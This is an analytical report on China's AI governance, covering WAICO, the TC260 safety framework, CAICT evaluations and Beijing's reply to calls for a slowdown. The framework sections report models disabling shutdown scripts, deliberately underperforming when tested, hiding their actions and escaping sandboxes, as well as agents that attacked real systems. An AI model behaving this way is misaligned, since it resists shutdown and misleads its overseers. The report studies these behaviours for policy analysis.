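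The Bletchley Declaration, which China joined on 1 November 2023, describes AI risk in stronger terms than either Chinese text. It warns of potential "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and of problems of control that arise when a system does not follow human intent. It names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. The Initiative, issued two weeks earlier, does not single out the most capable models.

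China thus endorsed a warning about catastrophe that it had not raised itself, and it signed the declaration even though the text left out its usual complaint about technology restrictions. The Initiative had a different audience, since many governments at the Belt and Road Forum were more worried about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. The contrast between the two texts is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese officials privately feared in 2023, but it shows which subjects they chose when they wrote the text themselves.

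### The General Assembly resolution and the 2025 Action Plan

After Bletchley, Chinese diplomats at the UN concentrated on "capacity-building", or helping countries acquire the equipment, skills and institutions they need to use AI. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the subject by consensus. More than 140 countries, about three-quarters of the UN's members, co-sponsored it, according to a November 2026 commentary in the *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper. However, General Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations, and countries that supported sharing AI did not necessarily agree about its dangers.

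China followed the resolution with a Group of Friends, an informal group of UN members interested in capacity-building, and with its own action plan. In October 2026 it published a progress report on the plan. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *2026年10月26日外交部发言人郭嘉昆主持例行记者会* (2026) records how spokesman Guo Jiakun described the report at a press conference on 26 October. Guo said that access to technology was the starting point and independent development the goal, and that every country should be able to develop AI for itself. He did not mention risk or human control in his answer. Three days earlier, Foreign Minister Wang Yi had announced eight steps to improve global governance, which Xinhua's Chinese-language report lists in full. The only one about AI was the publication of the same progress report.

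Safety has a larger place in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the World AI Conference released in July 2025. Most of its 13 points are about infrastructure, data, industry, energy and similar subjects. The safety proposals are mainly in the tenth point of the text, which appears in English as Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025):

- assess AI risks promptly and prepare specific measures against them
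- set up a system for testing AI and manage it according to its category and level of risk
- share information about threats and build emergency response mechanisms
- spend more on research to make AI interpretable, transparent and safe
- explore ways of tracing AI services, to prevent misuse

The drafters also suggested platforms through which countries could recognise one another's safety assessments, and safety guidelines for open-source communities. They supported a new UN scientific panel on AI and a new UN global dialogue on AI governance.

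Sharing information about threats could be useful, because an attack that works against a bank or power company in one country may soon work in another. The plan is also more specific than the Initiative about emergencies. But it drops the wording about keeping AI "under human control" and the reference to terrorists. It keeps "controllability" as a general goal, though the term is still ambiguous. The plan has no deadlines, sets aside no money and gives no agency responsibility for the safety measures, which is probably why Concordia AI could not tell how anyone would implement them.

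Officials published two more plans on the day of Xi's speech in July 2026. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, issued one with other departments. Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026) lists that plan's eight areas, from data and computing power to governance and ethics. The industry ministry helped guide the other plan, on AI ethics. The ethics plan calls on countries to act "in light of their national conditions", according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). This wording lets each government decide how much to do.

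### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The most substantial result of this diplomacy is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. Eight more countries then joined, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members: 16 from Asia, 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran. By November there were 38 members.

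SESEC's list does not include the United States or any European Union member. China is the only country on it whose companies build models close to the frontier, so a WAICO safety rule would apply to Chinese developers but not to American ones. The Chinese government would therefore have little reason to propose a strict rule.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO's purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". A Council of members makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. SESEC summarises WAICO's work under three priorities: helping developing countries build their AI skills and technology, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work on AI.

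Safety is among the organisation's general aims but is not one of these priorities. RCC, a body of mostly post-Soviet telecommunications authorities, also lists the aims in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), with safe and ethical AI after wider cooperation and access. SESEC's summary of the agreement includes no power to test models, inspect developers or require accident reports. However, the Council may create working groups and subsidiary bodies. One of these could do some of the work of the international body that the Venice signatories proposed in 2024 to coordinate incident reports and warning signs.

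On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing WAICO, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. China was the first member to ratify it. A foreign ministry spokesman called this proof of "sincere willingness and firm commitment", according to the business news site Yicai. He added that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation with developing countries and on capacity-building.

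### A UN system or influence abroad

Defenders of China's diplomacy see it as a sincere offer to govern AI through the UN. The *Guangming Daily* commentary argues that AI is advancing faster than the rules for it, that existing governance is fragmented, and that developing countries have too small a role in it. The complaint about representation is fair, because small groups of rich countries have written many of the best-known international principles on AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres seems to agree with much of this argument. He attended the signing in Shanghai, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative.

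China's position has also been consistent. Zhang told the Security Council that his government had proposed an international mechanism on AI security in February 2023, before Xi announced the Initiative. In November 2025, China's contribution to a UN science and technology commission still opened with the Initiative's text. When China agreed to a separate AI dialogue with the United States in September 2026, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (Global Times, 2026) reported that the foreign ministry continued to call the UN the main channel.

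WAICO does not fit this reading well. In 2023 China supported talks "within the United Nations framework" about an institution to govern AI. WAICO, which China founded three years later, is independent of the UN, has its headquarters in Shanghai and, according to SESEC, has little power to govern anyone. Supporting the UN is one of its three priorities, so the two organisations could complement each other, but China will have more influence in WAICO than it has at the UN.

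The opposing view is that China mainly wants influence among developing countries. SESEC sees WAICO as the result of years of Chinese effort to shape an alternative to existing rules. It compares the organisation to the Belt and Road programme and asks whether members will have a real say or just adopt Chinese-led standards. Matching countries that need AI with suppliers could also help Chinese companies find customers. But a desire for influence does not fully explain why Zhang brought up a stop button at the Security Council, since he could have pleased developing countries by talking only about equal access.

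Nearly all the resources China has promised are for access and skills. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the training places, cooperation centres and weather-warning system that Xi offered in Shanghai. The weather system may well save lives, but it is unrelated to the dangers of AI, and the list includes no fund for safety research.

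The new institutions show a similar preference. WAICO has a treaty, a headquarters, a Council and a Secretariat, while in mid-2025 there was no sign that China's AI safety association had dedicated staff or its own budget. The NDRC, which mainly handles economic development, said in early November that it was working to get WAICO running. WAICO was still deciding on its leadership after the signing, so it is too early to judge from its budget and hiring how much it will do about safety.

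Ratifying a treaty and hosting an organisation take more effort than signing the Bletchley Declaration, so China evidently wants WAICO to succeed. But it would have the same reasons to ratify even if its leaders did not fear catastrophic AI, because the agreement doesn't appear to limit what Chinese companies may build. On the evidence so far, China's offer to share AI with developing countries is sincere and also serves its own interests, with safety a secondary aim. The lower priority of safety in this offer is limited evidence of how worried the leaders are, since a government that feared its own companies' models would act first through its domestic regulators.

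## The cyberspace regulator's AI safety framework and the rules around it

The CAC has more direct power over Chinese AI companies than any other regulator. Its fullest treatment of extreme risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, the standards committee it guides, has published every September since 2024. Each edition classifies AI risks, matches them with countermeasures and advises developers and users. All three editions include the possibility that people will lose control of AI, in increasingly definite wording. The rules the CAC can enforce deal mostly with other harms.

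### Three editions on loss of control

| Edition | Wording on loss of control (paraphrased) |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Nobody can rule out that future AI will obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | AI's intelligence could make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap", after which it obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power |
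| September 2026 | AI already shows a trend towards recursive self-improvement; models may deceive testers, hide their abilities and refuse instructions |

The 2024 edition contained the first explicit scenario of this kind in a Chinese AI safety framework, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Two of its elements, replication and power seeking, were among the red lines that scientists had proposed in Beijing six months earlier. Self-awareness was not among them, although Gao Wen and his colleagues had worried about "autonomous consciousness" in 2021. Self-awareness adds little to the danger, because a system could copy itself or seize resources without being conscious.

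The "leap" in the 2025 edition is a more useful addition, because regulators could watch gradual improvements in AI and respond in time, but a sudden jump might leave them too late. TC260 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development, and mentioned AI "breaking loose". Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a Beijing Institute of Technology professor who wrote a Chinese explainer of the second edition, considered its treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates.

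TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer treats all of the danger as a future one. Its preface says a self-accelerating trend has already appeared, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this progress will go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

The third edition also lists disobedience and deception as model defects, in the same group as hallucination, the tendency to make things up. To complete a task, a model may break rules, bypass safeguards, and obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation. It may also deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

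A boxed note gives examples from industry reports. After users told them to shut down, some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Some recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of isolated test environments and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no companies, but the last example resembles the July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents, which the model-sharing platform Hugging Face investigated. The drafters say such behaviour makes it harder to control a system, interrupt it or trust its safety test results.

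The drafters put AI escaping human control in a separate category, secondary risks, and write that it "may even" happen, without claiming that it already has. The distinction is reasonable, because developers can still correct a model that disables one script. They also use *shikong* for smaller failures, such as a single warehouse robot going out of control and setting off a chain of accidents.

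Part of the 2026 text evidently comes from Xi. In its principle on preventing loss of control, TC260 calls for laws and regulations, technology monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. Xi had used almost exactly these words in Shanghai less than two months earlier.

Some of the vocabulary probably passed from the regulator to Xi. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, compared the framework's three editions in a state television interview, copied by the overseas Chinese news site 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said that the first edition concentrated on risks within AI and in its use, while the second paid more attention to secondary (*yansheng*) risks. Both terms were therefore familiar to the regulator's experts when Xi spoke of *neisheng* and *yansheng* risks in July 2026. His speechwriters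 may have taken them from the framework or from the people who wrote it.

The third edition's general principles call for prompt measures against dangers to human survival and active research on shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. But they also make promoting AI innovation the "first priority". The list of risks within AI includes the danger that "certain countries", an obvious reference to the United States, will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software.

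Fear of American models may also explain some of the new material on cyberattacks. The day before the third edition came out, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. But fear of foreigners using AI against China does not explain the boxed note on disobedient models, which is about AI that defies whoever is using it.

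### Who writes the framework, and its legal status

TC260 organised the third edition under the CAC's guidance. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Research, the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, and unnamed research institutes and companies among the contributors. TC260 worked on the 2025 edition with CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team. According to Sheehan and Singer, that edition's acknowledgments include Alibaba and Huawei.

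The framework therefore reflects the thinking of the regulator's technical staff and outside experts. This makes its warnings about loss of control better evidence of official concern than a professor's speech would be. It also gives companies a chance to argue against advice they would find expensive.

None of the editions is binding. The law firm Haynes Boone, in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, calls the first "non-binding yet helpful guidance", and Sheehan and Singer say the second is not a binding regulatory document. Wen says the same of the third, but he compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. A company would not break the law by ignoring the advice, but it might have more trouble with the CAC, which also handles its registration.

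The CAC seems to prefer this approach for now. After its rules on generative AI, it did not rush to issue more binding ones and has kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. A yearly document is easier to correct than a law, which is useful when the technology changes so fast. It also lets officials acknowledge a danger without imposing any cost on the industry.

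### What the framework asks of developers

The 2025 edition contains several countermeasures against extreme risks. Sheehan and Singer highlight three:

- Developers should keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on missiles out of the training data.
- A human control system should operate at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision.
- Systems should have "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for use in extreme situations.

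The edition also warns that defects in an open-source model can spread to the products that others build on it. It proposes strengthening the assessment of such defects, a remedy that Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying because it gives developers little to act on.

A circuit breaker only works if the AI system cannot disable it, so developers need controls that the model cannot reach. The shutdown scripts in the 2026 edition's own examples failed because the system could disable them. Hu Naying, deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute and a signatory of the scientists' 2025 Shanghai statement, made a similar argument in an October 2026 newspaper article. She wrote that telling a model not to go online is no substitute for isolating it from the network. She recommended giving agents as few permissions as possible and requiring a person to confirm any operation involving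 money, important data or production equipment.

Under the third edition, companies should match their safeguards to the level of risk, judged by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央广网, adds that companies should build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Research describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

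That system is incomplete. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's support centre says China still needs regular professional tests for polluted training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. He does not mention tests for deception or escape. If officials lack routine tests for these more familiar problems, they are unlikely to have reliable tests for a model that deliberately hides what it can do.

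The amount of space given to each topic also suggests that the drafters are paying more practical attention to AI agents than to secondary risks, which range from effects on society to escape from human control. In the Chinese version, the technical countermeasures for all secondary risks take up about one page, while an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents takes up nine. Agents that misuse passwords or permissions are already a problem for companies, and the remedies are much better understood.

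### Rules, guidelines and drafts

Companies' legal obligations come from other documents. The table lists the main measures as of early December 2026, along with the most closely related guidelines and drafts.

| Measure | Status | Main concern | Extreme risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding; in force since August 2023 | Forbidden content, personal data, discrimination; assessment and filing before public launch | No |
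| Labelling of AI-generated content | In force since 2025 | Fake or misleading content | No |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding; in force since January 2026 | AI's place in cybersecurity policy | No new duties for developers |
| TC260's emergency-response guide (2025) | Voluntary | Classifying and handling AI incidents | Not explicitly |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Issued, but guidance rather than law | Agents that misbehave, attackers, faulty systems | Partly |
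| AI export controls (autumn 2026) | New in October 2026 | Foreign access to Chinese AI | At most indirectly |
| General AI law | Not enacted | Would cover AI as a whole | In some scholars' drafts |

### What the binding rules cover

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, the core of the system, require companies to keep forbidden content out of their services, protect personal data and avoid discrimination. A service that can influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and a filing with the CAC. Sheehan and Singer conclude that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

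The measures apply to services for the public in China and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A company could therefore train a powerful model and use it internally, even to improve the next model, without being covered by these rules. This is a serious gap if the danger is recursive self-improvement, which would probably begin inside a company.

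According to ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, holds that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not currently require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Instead, the state relies mainly on researchers to behave ethically and to tell officials promptly about problems. But the researchers who see a problem first may work for a company that wants to release the model quickly.

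The filing system could still be useful against extreme risks. It already lets the CAC delay a public launch, and officials could add tests for weapons assistance, deception or resistance to shutdown without creating a new agency. To cover the risk of self-improvement, they would also have to extend the filing requirement to models used internally.

According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the new passage on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law mainly signals the subject's importance and repeats the commitment to both development and safety. The passage creates no binding obligations for AI developers and does not directly address risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. However, it puts AI safety into national legislation, which regulators can cite if they later write more detailed rules.

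### Emergency response and AI agents

On 22 September 2025, a week after the second edition of the framework, TC260 published a practice guide on responding to AI emergencies. It sets out how to classify an incident, grade its severity and respond. The guide came within five months of the April 2025 study session, where Xi had asked for emergency-response systems.

The guide is not compulsory, and AI Safety in China notes that it does not explicitly address frontier risks. In a January 2026 draft, TC260 describes its practice guides as technical documents that spread knowledge of standards and offer practical advice. A company could still use the guide's procedure if an AI agent began attacking outside systems, because staff would need to judge the damage and decide whom to inform whatever the cause.

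The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, which the CAC issued jointly with other departments, come closest to turning the framework's concern about control into instructions for companies. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its autonomous decisions. The guidelines list security risks including data poisoning, manipulation of algorithms, system vulnerabilities and "operational loss of control".

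Reuters describes these as requirements, but guidelines rank below laws and formal ministry regulations. The duty to "improve" an ability is also difficult to enforce without a standard for how quickly a company must be able to stop an agent, and in what share of cases. "Operational loss of control" covers much smaller problems than AI competing with humanity for power, probably including an agent that deletes the wrong files. Still, the ability to interrupt today's agents is a sensible first step towards controlling stronger ones.

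The rapid spread of OpenClaw, an AI agent, had already increased the pressure for guidance on agents. In February and March 2026, several agencies warned of security flaws, malicious plug-ins and hidden instructions on web pages that could make the agent leak data. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing it. Concordia AI expected the episode to speed up China's existing work on agent standards. The agencies were reacting to ordinary security problems in a product people were using, so the agent guidelines are weak evidence of fear about superintelligence.

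### Export controls

The new export controls govern who outside China can obtain Chinese AI. Officials had been discussing them privately since June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry led the talks, which involved the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

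The controls had moved beyond the proposal stage by 29 October, when Concordia AI published a brief on "China's new AI export controls" and described them as "not the end of open weight".

A limit on exports could make catastrophic misuse less likely if it kept models with strong hacking or biological abilities away from foreign criminals, but it would not stop a company from building a dangerous model or using it domestically. Officials could also want the limit for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preserving a technological lead. The commerce ministry led the discussions, which fits an economic motive at least as well as a fear of disaster.

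Rules based on a model's capability would be closer to the scientists' proposals. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" to balance the risks of open-weight models against their benefits. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University have suggested basing such tiers on a model's capability and how widely it could spread. They also want a permanent centre to assess open-source models. They do not think these models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that a jump in capabilities could quickly change that.

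### A general AI law

China's cabinet, the State Council, announced plans for an AI law in 2023. Later legislative plans were vaguer, and by late 2025 Concordia AI judged that lawmakers were still considering a comprehensive law but did not treat it as urgent. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. He was speaking to foreign governments, and the research he described is still some way from a bill.

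Scholars have gone further in their own drafts. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who leads one of the two main drafting groups, argues that existing rules are fragmented and weakly implemented, with unclear authority. He rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. In a 2025 essay, he proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

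Such a power would be a much more credible signal than anything in the framework, because it would let the government stop a project that a Chinese company wanted to finish. It would also cover development, which the generative AI measures mostly leave out. But Zhou places it among the further measures that should follow a general law, and he acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether such a law is needed now.

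In early 2026 his group outlined changes for a fourth version of its model law. Under the outline, developers would monitor, assess and prevent catastrophic crises that could arise from technical loss of control or a chain of failures. In an article that state media shared widely, the other main group, at China University of Political Science and Law, called for accountability for extreme risks, with warning and emergency procedures.

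Concordia AI thinks this makes any eventual law more likely to mention extreme risks. But the drafts are not government bills, and Geopolitechs cautions that the lively academic debate on AI governance seems to have had limited influence on policy.

### How CAICT ranks the risk

In a November 2025 report, CAICT gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority, which is the clearest evidence that people close to the government rank the risk fairly low. The report weighs how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. An AGI that became self-aware and escaped control scored very high on severity but low on the other two.

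According to Concordia AI, risks that are serious, likely and already present in current systems have high priority, while data leaks by chatbots in certain industries have medium priority because they are common but less harmful. Such leaks therefore rank above an AI system escaping human control.

This is a reasonable way to set a regulator's short-term priorities. It works less well for a catastrophe that has never happened, since the risk will always look unlikely and immature until shortly before the catastrophe happens. CAICT partly allows for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

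The ranking does not bind the CAC, and CAICT's parent ministry exists largely to promote industry, but other official activity at the time was consistent with the ranking. In November 2025 an expert group co-led by Zeng Yi at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed international emergency procedures that could include suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. Political leaders did not make extreme risks a theme of the conference. The official summaries of its opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety.

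Hu still took a middle position after the incidents of 2026. She wrote that they did not prove that AI was generally out of control or conscious. Some testers had also switched off the safeguards that protect ordinary users. But she thought the gap between AI's abilities and the limits on its behaviour had become visible, and that China should act before the risk spread widely. Her article suggests that at least one of CAICT's safety specialists now sees an urgent problem in existing models. It does not revise the 2025 ranking, which was about future AGI.

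### What CAICT tests

CAICT's first AI Safety Benchmark, in April 2024, tested for an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity". In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Jeffrey Ding notes that the published results later narrowed, with the update for the first quarter of 2025 reporting only on hallucination.

In July 2025 CAICT also released tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. These results are relevant to large-scale cyberattacks because they measure whether a model helps an attacker, but they don't measure whether it would act against its user. CAICT observed in its November report that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier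 risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

On 10 February 2026, eleven weeks after that report, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. It added categories for frontier safety (self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields), for agents, and for AI in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport. CAICT was evidently willing to prepare tests for a danger it had just ranked as medium-low, in keeping with its advice on technical preparation.

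CAICT's new benchmark includes frontier risks, but Concordia AI could not tell when systematic evaluation of them would begin, because the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the benchmark. The year's first results were for agents on phones and other devices, and many of these agents did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks. Companies register for the tests voluntarily and can earn certificates. CAICT usually publishes results without naming the models, which makes it hard for outsiders to put pressure on the worst performers.

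By October 2026, CAICT had done some testing closer to the risks described in the framework. Hu reports that it tried to reproduce the recent incidents and found that some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain test conditions. She acknowledges that China's evaluation methods are incomplete for research and development, dangerous autonomous abilities and monitoring after release. She recommends independent tests before highly autonomous models are released and new tests after major updates, and warns against letting safety requirements "stay on paper".

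### From the framework to enforceable rules

Some of the framework's advice quickly became practice. In January 2025, four months after the first edition, TC260 published a plan for the technical standards needed to implement the framework. Standards on labelling AI-generated content took effect about a year after the framework was published. Labelling could move quickly because the CAC had required labels on some synthetic media since 2023 and officials were already familiar with the aim of preventing deception of the public.

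Extreme risks also entered the standards plans early, as Concordia AI noted in its review of the first months of 2025, but work on them has been slower. The closest thing to a rule on loss of control is the agent guidelines of May 2026, which appeared 20 months after the first edition. They cover loss of control only narrowly, leaving out self-replication, power seeking and a sudden leap in intelligence. None of the binding domestic rules described above requires developers to test for those dangers or to stop work if they find them.

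TC260 is preparing more standards. Ten days after the second edition, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. In April 2026 its priorities still included risk grading, along with agent safety and safety guardrails. In May more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended a meeting of TC260's AI safety working group, which discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Many Chinese national standards are voluntary, so companies may not have to follow even a finished standard unless a regulator orders them to.

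The progress on labels shows that the CAC can turn advice into obligations within about a year when it knows what it wants companies to do. Its slower progress on loss of control could mean that officials give the danger a lower priority, as CAICT did in 2025, or that nobody yet has a test reliable enough to put into a rule. Hu's account of the missing evaluation methods supports the second explanation, but it doesn't fully account for the slower progress. Officials could require companies to report serious incidents, or to notify the government before training their most powerful models, without first knowing how to detect a deceptive model.

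## Beijing's response to calls for a slowdown, and the talks with Washington

In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies backed a proposal for an industry-wide slowdown. Chinese officials had warned about AI for years without having to give up much. A slowdown would have delayed technology that the Party badly wants, so their reaction to the proposal is a better test of those warnings than another speech would be. The test is imperfect because the man who made the proposal also wanted to keep China behind.

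### What Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He named risks including loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He expected progress to "still seem fast", so he was not asking for a halt.

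ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Anthropic's CEO as writing that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". But he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger", and he wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

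By that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* by the technology commentator Parekh (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had argued against a slowdown two days earlier. Parekh understood the plan as an offer by the companies to slow themselves down and a request that government apply the limits to everyone.

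### Replies from Beijing

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay on Monday. He said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interest and that he wanted all parties to promote "open and inclusive" AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). In Xinhua's account, he did not discuss whether the risks were real, rule out a slowdown, or name terms on which China might accept one. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) treats the reply as a rejection. It was one in practice, though the leadership could easily revise a spokesman's answer.

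In a blunter editorial on 13 September, the *Global Times* granted that the essay appeared to be about global AI security but called it a "Cold War playbook" for the industry, full of measures to contain China, ABC News reports. Experts who spoke to the newspaper that month made much the same complaint about Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate.

A friendly reply was unlikely because the FBI and two other US agencies had accused Chinese developers the week before of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models, including Anthropic's. The method, called distillation, involves training one model on another's outputs. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI.

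Refusing to slow down also fitted what state media had told the Chinese public. In July, Xinhua's commentary on Xi's Shanghai speech, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), said that keeping AI controllable did not mean shackling its development. It also treated loss of control as a danger that could harm human welfare. Xinhua evidently saw no contradiction, because it expected laws, monitoring and emergency systems to deal with the danger while development continued.

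Chinese academics had discussed a pause more patiently. Before September, a research centre at Fudan University analysed an earlier Anthropic report on a conditional pause. The analysis explains why one laboratory stopping alone would achieve little, and sets out the condition that leading laboratories in several countries stop together, with a way to verify that they had.

Cai Cuihong, the centre's deputy director, had already written that China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States defined alone, though she wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports and methods for testing models. Concordia AI's newsletter quotes her in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from May 2026. A slowdown that came with American chip controls was close to what she had ruled out. Her objection is more useful than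 the *Global Times* editorial's because it implies terms that China might accept.

### Chen Yixin's essay

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published a long article on AI risk in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Its title, given in Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), translates roughly as "Build a Solid AI Security Barrier on All Fronts and Promote the Healthy, Orderly Development of AI". Articles like this take time to write and approve, so Chen was probably not replying to Amodei.

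The financial news site JRJ printed his six risks in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). In Chen's order, they are:

1. Political security. Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply, which threatens the political system and its ideology.
2. Cyberattacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a stage in which AI finds software flaws in bulk and links them into attacks, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.
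3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign intelligence agencies collect data with AI, and Chinese users send sensitive information abroad through foreign AI products. Intruders can also take over open-source agents such as OpenClaw.
4. Unequal development. "Relevant countries" use blacklists, export controls and closed technology to hold others back.
5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms, corrupted data and automated decisions can worsen bias and make it hard to assign responsibility, while the law lags behind.
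6. War. Whoever has the better algorithms can seize the initiative on the battlefield, as the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel showed.

None of these six risks involves AI escaping human control. The fifth comes closest because it concerns systems whose decisions people cannot explain, but there Chen worries about bias and accountability. The other five are about hostile people or rival states. Chen put the regime's security first, and the only models he named as a threat to infrastructure were American.

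Chen had a practical reason to single out Mythos. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but judged it too dangerous for public release because of its hacking ability. Chinese officials asked for access and did not get it, according to a ChinaFile contributor. An intelligence chief would worry about such a model if his country could not use or inspect it, even if he thought it would always follow instructions.

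China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists Chen's proposals, which include stronger security reviews, a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, more research on chips and software, and faster work on laws. He wanted these laws to cover AI research and development as well as use. That could matter for extreme risks, because the current generative AI measures don't cover models that companies keep for internal use. He also attacked "hegemonism and technological barriers".

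Chen's silence about runaway AI is only weak evidence of what the wider leadership thinks, because ministers usually write about their own responsibilities and his ministry's work is counterintelligence. Xi had spoken of loss of control in July, and the day after Chen's article TC260 issued the third edition of its safety framework, which describes models that deceive testers. Concordia AI reports that in May even the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with Chen's ministry, warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social security problems.

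The magazine that published Chen also published a less guarded commentary, *智启新潮护安澜* (2026), which *Shaanxi Daily* carried on 15 September. The commentary described the OpenAI model behind the July intrusion at Hugging Face as *shikong* (out of control). It added that OpenAI had slowed part of its work on a later model, Astra, in August because Astra might have crossed a critical safety threshold. It presented both events as signs of the safety challenges that AI development must face, rather than as fearmongering.

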